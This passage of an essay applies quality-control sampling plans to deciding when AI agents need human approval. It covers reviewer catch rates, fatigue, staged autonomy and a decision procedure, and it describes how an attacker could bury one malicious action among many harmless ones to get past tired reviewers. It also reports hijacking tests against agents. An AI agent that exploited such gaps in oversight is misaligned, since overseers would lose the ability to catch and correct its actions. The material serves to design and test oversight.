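2. Then inspect only a random share of items, for example one in ten, and let the others through.
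3. If an inspected item is defective, go back to inspecting every item and start counting from zero.

Inspectors repair or replace every defective item they find. Let *L* be the length of the required run and *s* the share of items they sample. With a perfect inspector, completing a run takes an average of

*u* = (1 − (1 − *p*)ᴸ)/(*p*(1 − *p*)ᴸ)

items. The sampling that follows lasts an average of *v* = 1/(*sp*) items before the inspector finds a defect. In the long run, the inspector therefore checks a share (*u* + *sv*)/(*u* + *v*) of all items. For a run of 100 and a sample of one in ten, this gives:

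| Error rate | Share of items inspected | Errors let through per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 23% | 7.7 |
| 2% | 46% | 10.9 |
| 5% | 95% | 2.5 |

Inspection increases automatically as errors become more common. With these settings, no more than about 11 errors per 1,000 items get through in the long run, whatever the error rate.

But this guarantee depends on how many errors the inspector catches. If 5% of items are faulty, a perfect inspector has only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 items in a row, while a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors has a 51% chance. Under the same plan, that reviewer would look at 18% of items instead of 95%, and about 49 errors per 1,000 items would get through instead of 2.5. A team should therefore measure its reviewers' catch rate before using their approvals to decide when to give an agent more freedom.

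### When to step forward, step back or start again

In a staged release, reviewers similarly move from approving every case to checking a sample, as in the phases of Utah's AI prescribing pilots. A team could use Dodge's plan to decide when to change stages.

A run of 100 clean actions is weak evidence that an agent is safe. Writing about parts from suppliers, Baudin (2017) uses Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible error rate as equally likely. Under this rule, after *n* sound items and no faulty ones, the chance that the next is faulty is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 1% after 100. A team may want more confidence than this average gives. If it will accept at most one error in 500 for actions that are easy to undo, then by the rule of three it needs 1,500 clean actions if the reviewer catches every error, 3,000 if the reviewer catches half, and about 11,000 if the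 reviewer catches 13.6%. The team should also wait long enough for slow harm to appear.

When a sampled action turns out to be wrong, other errors have probably slipped through. If a reviewer checks a sample of one in ten actions and catches every error in it, an average of nine errors get past before the reviewer finds the first, whatever the error rate. If the reviewer catches only half the errors in the sample, the average is 19. After finding an error, the team should go back to requiring approval for every action of that kind and search the unreviewed ones for the same mistake. If nine undetected errors would be intolerable, sampling is the wrong method for that kind of action.

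Returning to full approval after every trivial slip would be excessive. Dodge and Mary Torrey later published a less strict version of the plan, in which inspectors return to checking everything only if they find a second defect soon after the first. That could suit formatting mistakes, but one leaked password should be enough to return an agent to full approval.

Evaluation should restart after a model update. The update can change the error rate overnight, so the old record no longer describes the agent. Suppose an update raises the error rate to 5% while a team is sampling one action in ten. Even a perfect reviewer would catch the first error only after the agent had taken an average of 200 actions. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the errors they see would catch one after about 1,470 actions, and some 73 errors would have got through by then.

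Hsu and colleagues apply the same idea to their proposed reliability profile, a document stating what an agent may do and under which controls. The profile can become invalid when the agent gets new tools or wider access, loses an important control, or has a model change that can alter tested behaviour. To avoid starting over each time, a team could first run the new model on a stored set of past tasks, including those where the old one failed. Good results would justify a shorter period of full approval. The team has to know when the model has changed, so its log should record the model version used for each action.

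### How many questions a reviewer can answer well

Each extra prompt can also lower the catch rate for later ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates this with 125 coding actions and a reviewer who gets steadily worse after a set number of reviews, called the capacity. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous actions got through. When the reviewer had to check every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through.

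The simulation shows how a policy that requires more approvals could let more harm through by tiring reviewers. An attacker could exploit this by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, 50 harmless actions gave the attacker a 40% chance of success under a policy that flagged 88% of routine actions for approval. Under one that flagged 26%, the attack didn't begin to work until there were about 100 harmless actions. Reviewer fatigue was an assumption of the simulation, so the results can't show how quickly real people tire.

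Fatigue also undermines Deming's all-or-none answer. If the first 50 reviews of the day are more effective than the next 50, a team should use them for the riskiest actions and rely on other controls for the rest. The team should also decide what happens when nobody responds to an approval request. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to someone else or, failing that, the software blocks the action.

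A company that claims to have a person approving its agent's actions should be able to show that the person actually reviews them. Hsu and colleagues propose a scale of autonomy on which an agent counts as human-approved only if the records show that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject its proposals. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the agent moves to a more autonomous tier, even if its settings require approval. Hsu and colleagues also suggest planting harmless but materially wrong proposals to measure how many the reviewers catch.

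The planted errors are the stronger part of this proposal, because signs of effort are easy to fake. Publishing the kinds of error planted and how many the reviewers stopped, such as 42 of 60 last quarter, would let a bank's customers or regulators compare the results with the risk instead of relying on the phrase "human in the loop". Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent with no human approval but a well-tested way to stop safely may be less dangerous than one relying on an inattentive person.

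### Replacing approval or keeping it

For obviously dangerous commands, the evidence favors replacing routine approval, because Anthropic's classifier stopped more than six times as many of them as people did. Approval prompts also interrupt work. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more pull requests, though busier developers may have been more likely to switch it on.

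Tests of hidden malicious instructions are harder to interpret. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tried 720 times to hijack agents running in auto mode and never succeeded. But with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models' own resistance probably explains most of the result.

The case for human approval is strongest for rare, serious actions. The reviewer may have information that no software has, such as whether a customer is about to withdraw from a deal. These decisions are also few enough for the reviewer to give each one proper attention, and approval means that somebody can answer for the outcome. AWS recommends stricter approval for financial transactions, data deletion and external messages, and Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes production changes.

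These positions mostly concern different actions, so they conflict less than they seem to. The harder disagreement is over who should have to prove their case. For routine actions that are easy to undo, those who want to keep approval should show that it catches something. Where an error could do lasting harm, especially to outsiders, those who want to remove approval should show that the replacement works at least as well. But keeping approval doesn't prove it works. In Sydney, nurses' second signatures on high-risk doses had no clear effect on errors.

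### A decision procedure

A team could go through these steps for each agent it uses:

1. **List the kinds of action the agent can take.** Separate those that differ in risk, such as reading a file, editing the project, emailing a customer and changing a live database. Include combinations, such as reading private data and then sending a message.
2. **Find out who could get hurt and whether anyone could undo it.** Count harm to outsiders. Test the undo step by using it.
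3. **Remove what the agent doesn't need.** Take away passwords and network access rather than relying on instructions, and set limits on amounts.
4. **Make the remaining actions reversible where possible, and add an automated check.** Measure how many errors that check misses and how many sound actions it blocks.
5. **Keep approval where the law requires it.** For everything else, work out the value of approval with low, middle and high estimates of *p* and *h*. Use the high estimates if the harm would be permanent.
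6. **If approval doesn't pay, ask whether the remaining risk, *ph*, is acceptable without it.** If it isn't, improve the review, find another control or don't let the agent take that action.
7. **Where approval stays, give reviewers a fair chance.** Limit the number of prompts, show the action's consequences, and block the action if nobody replies. Plant errors regularly to check that the catch rate is still high enough for review to pay.
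8. **Where approval may go, remove it in stages.** Approve every action until the clean run is long enough for the reviewer's catch rate, then review a random sample. Return to full approval after a serious error, and restart the count after any important change to the model, its tools or its access.

For the routine command, this procedure would probably lead to an automated check, a block on the worst commands and later review of a small sample. For the production change, it would lead to a tested way to withdraw the change. A person would also approve the change first, unless the ability to withdraw it keeps the harm from errors small.
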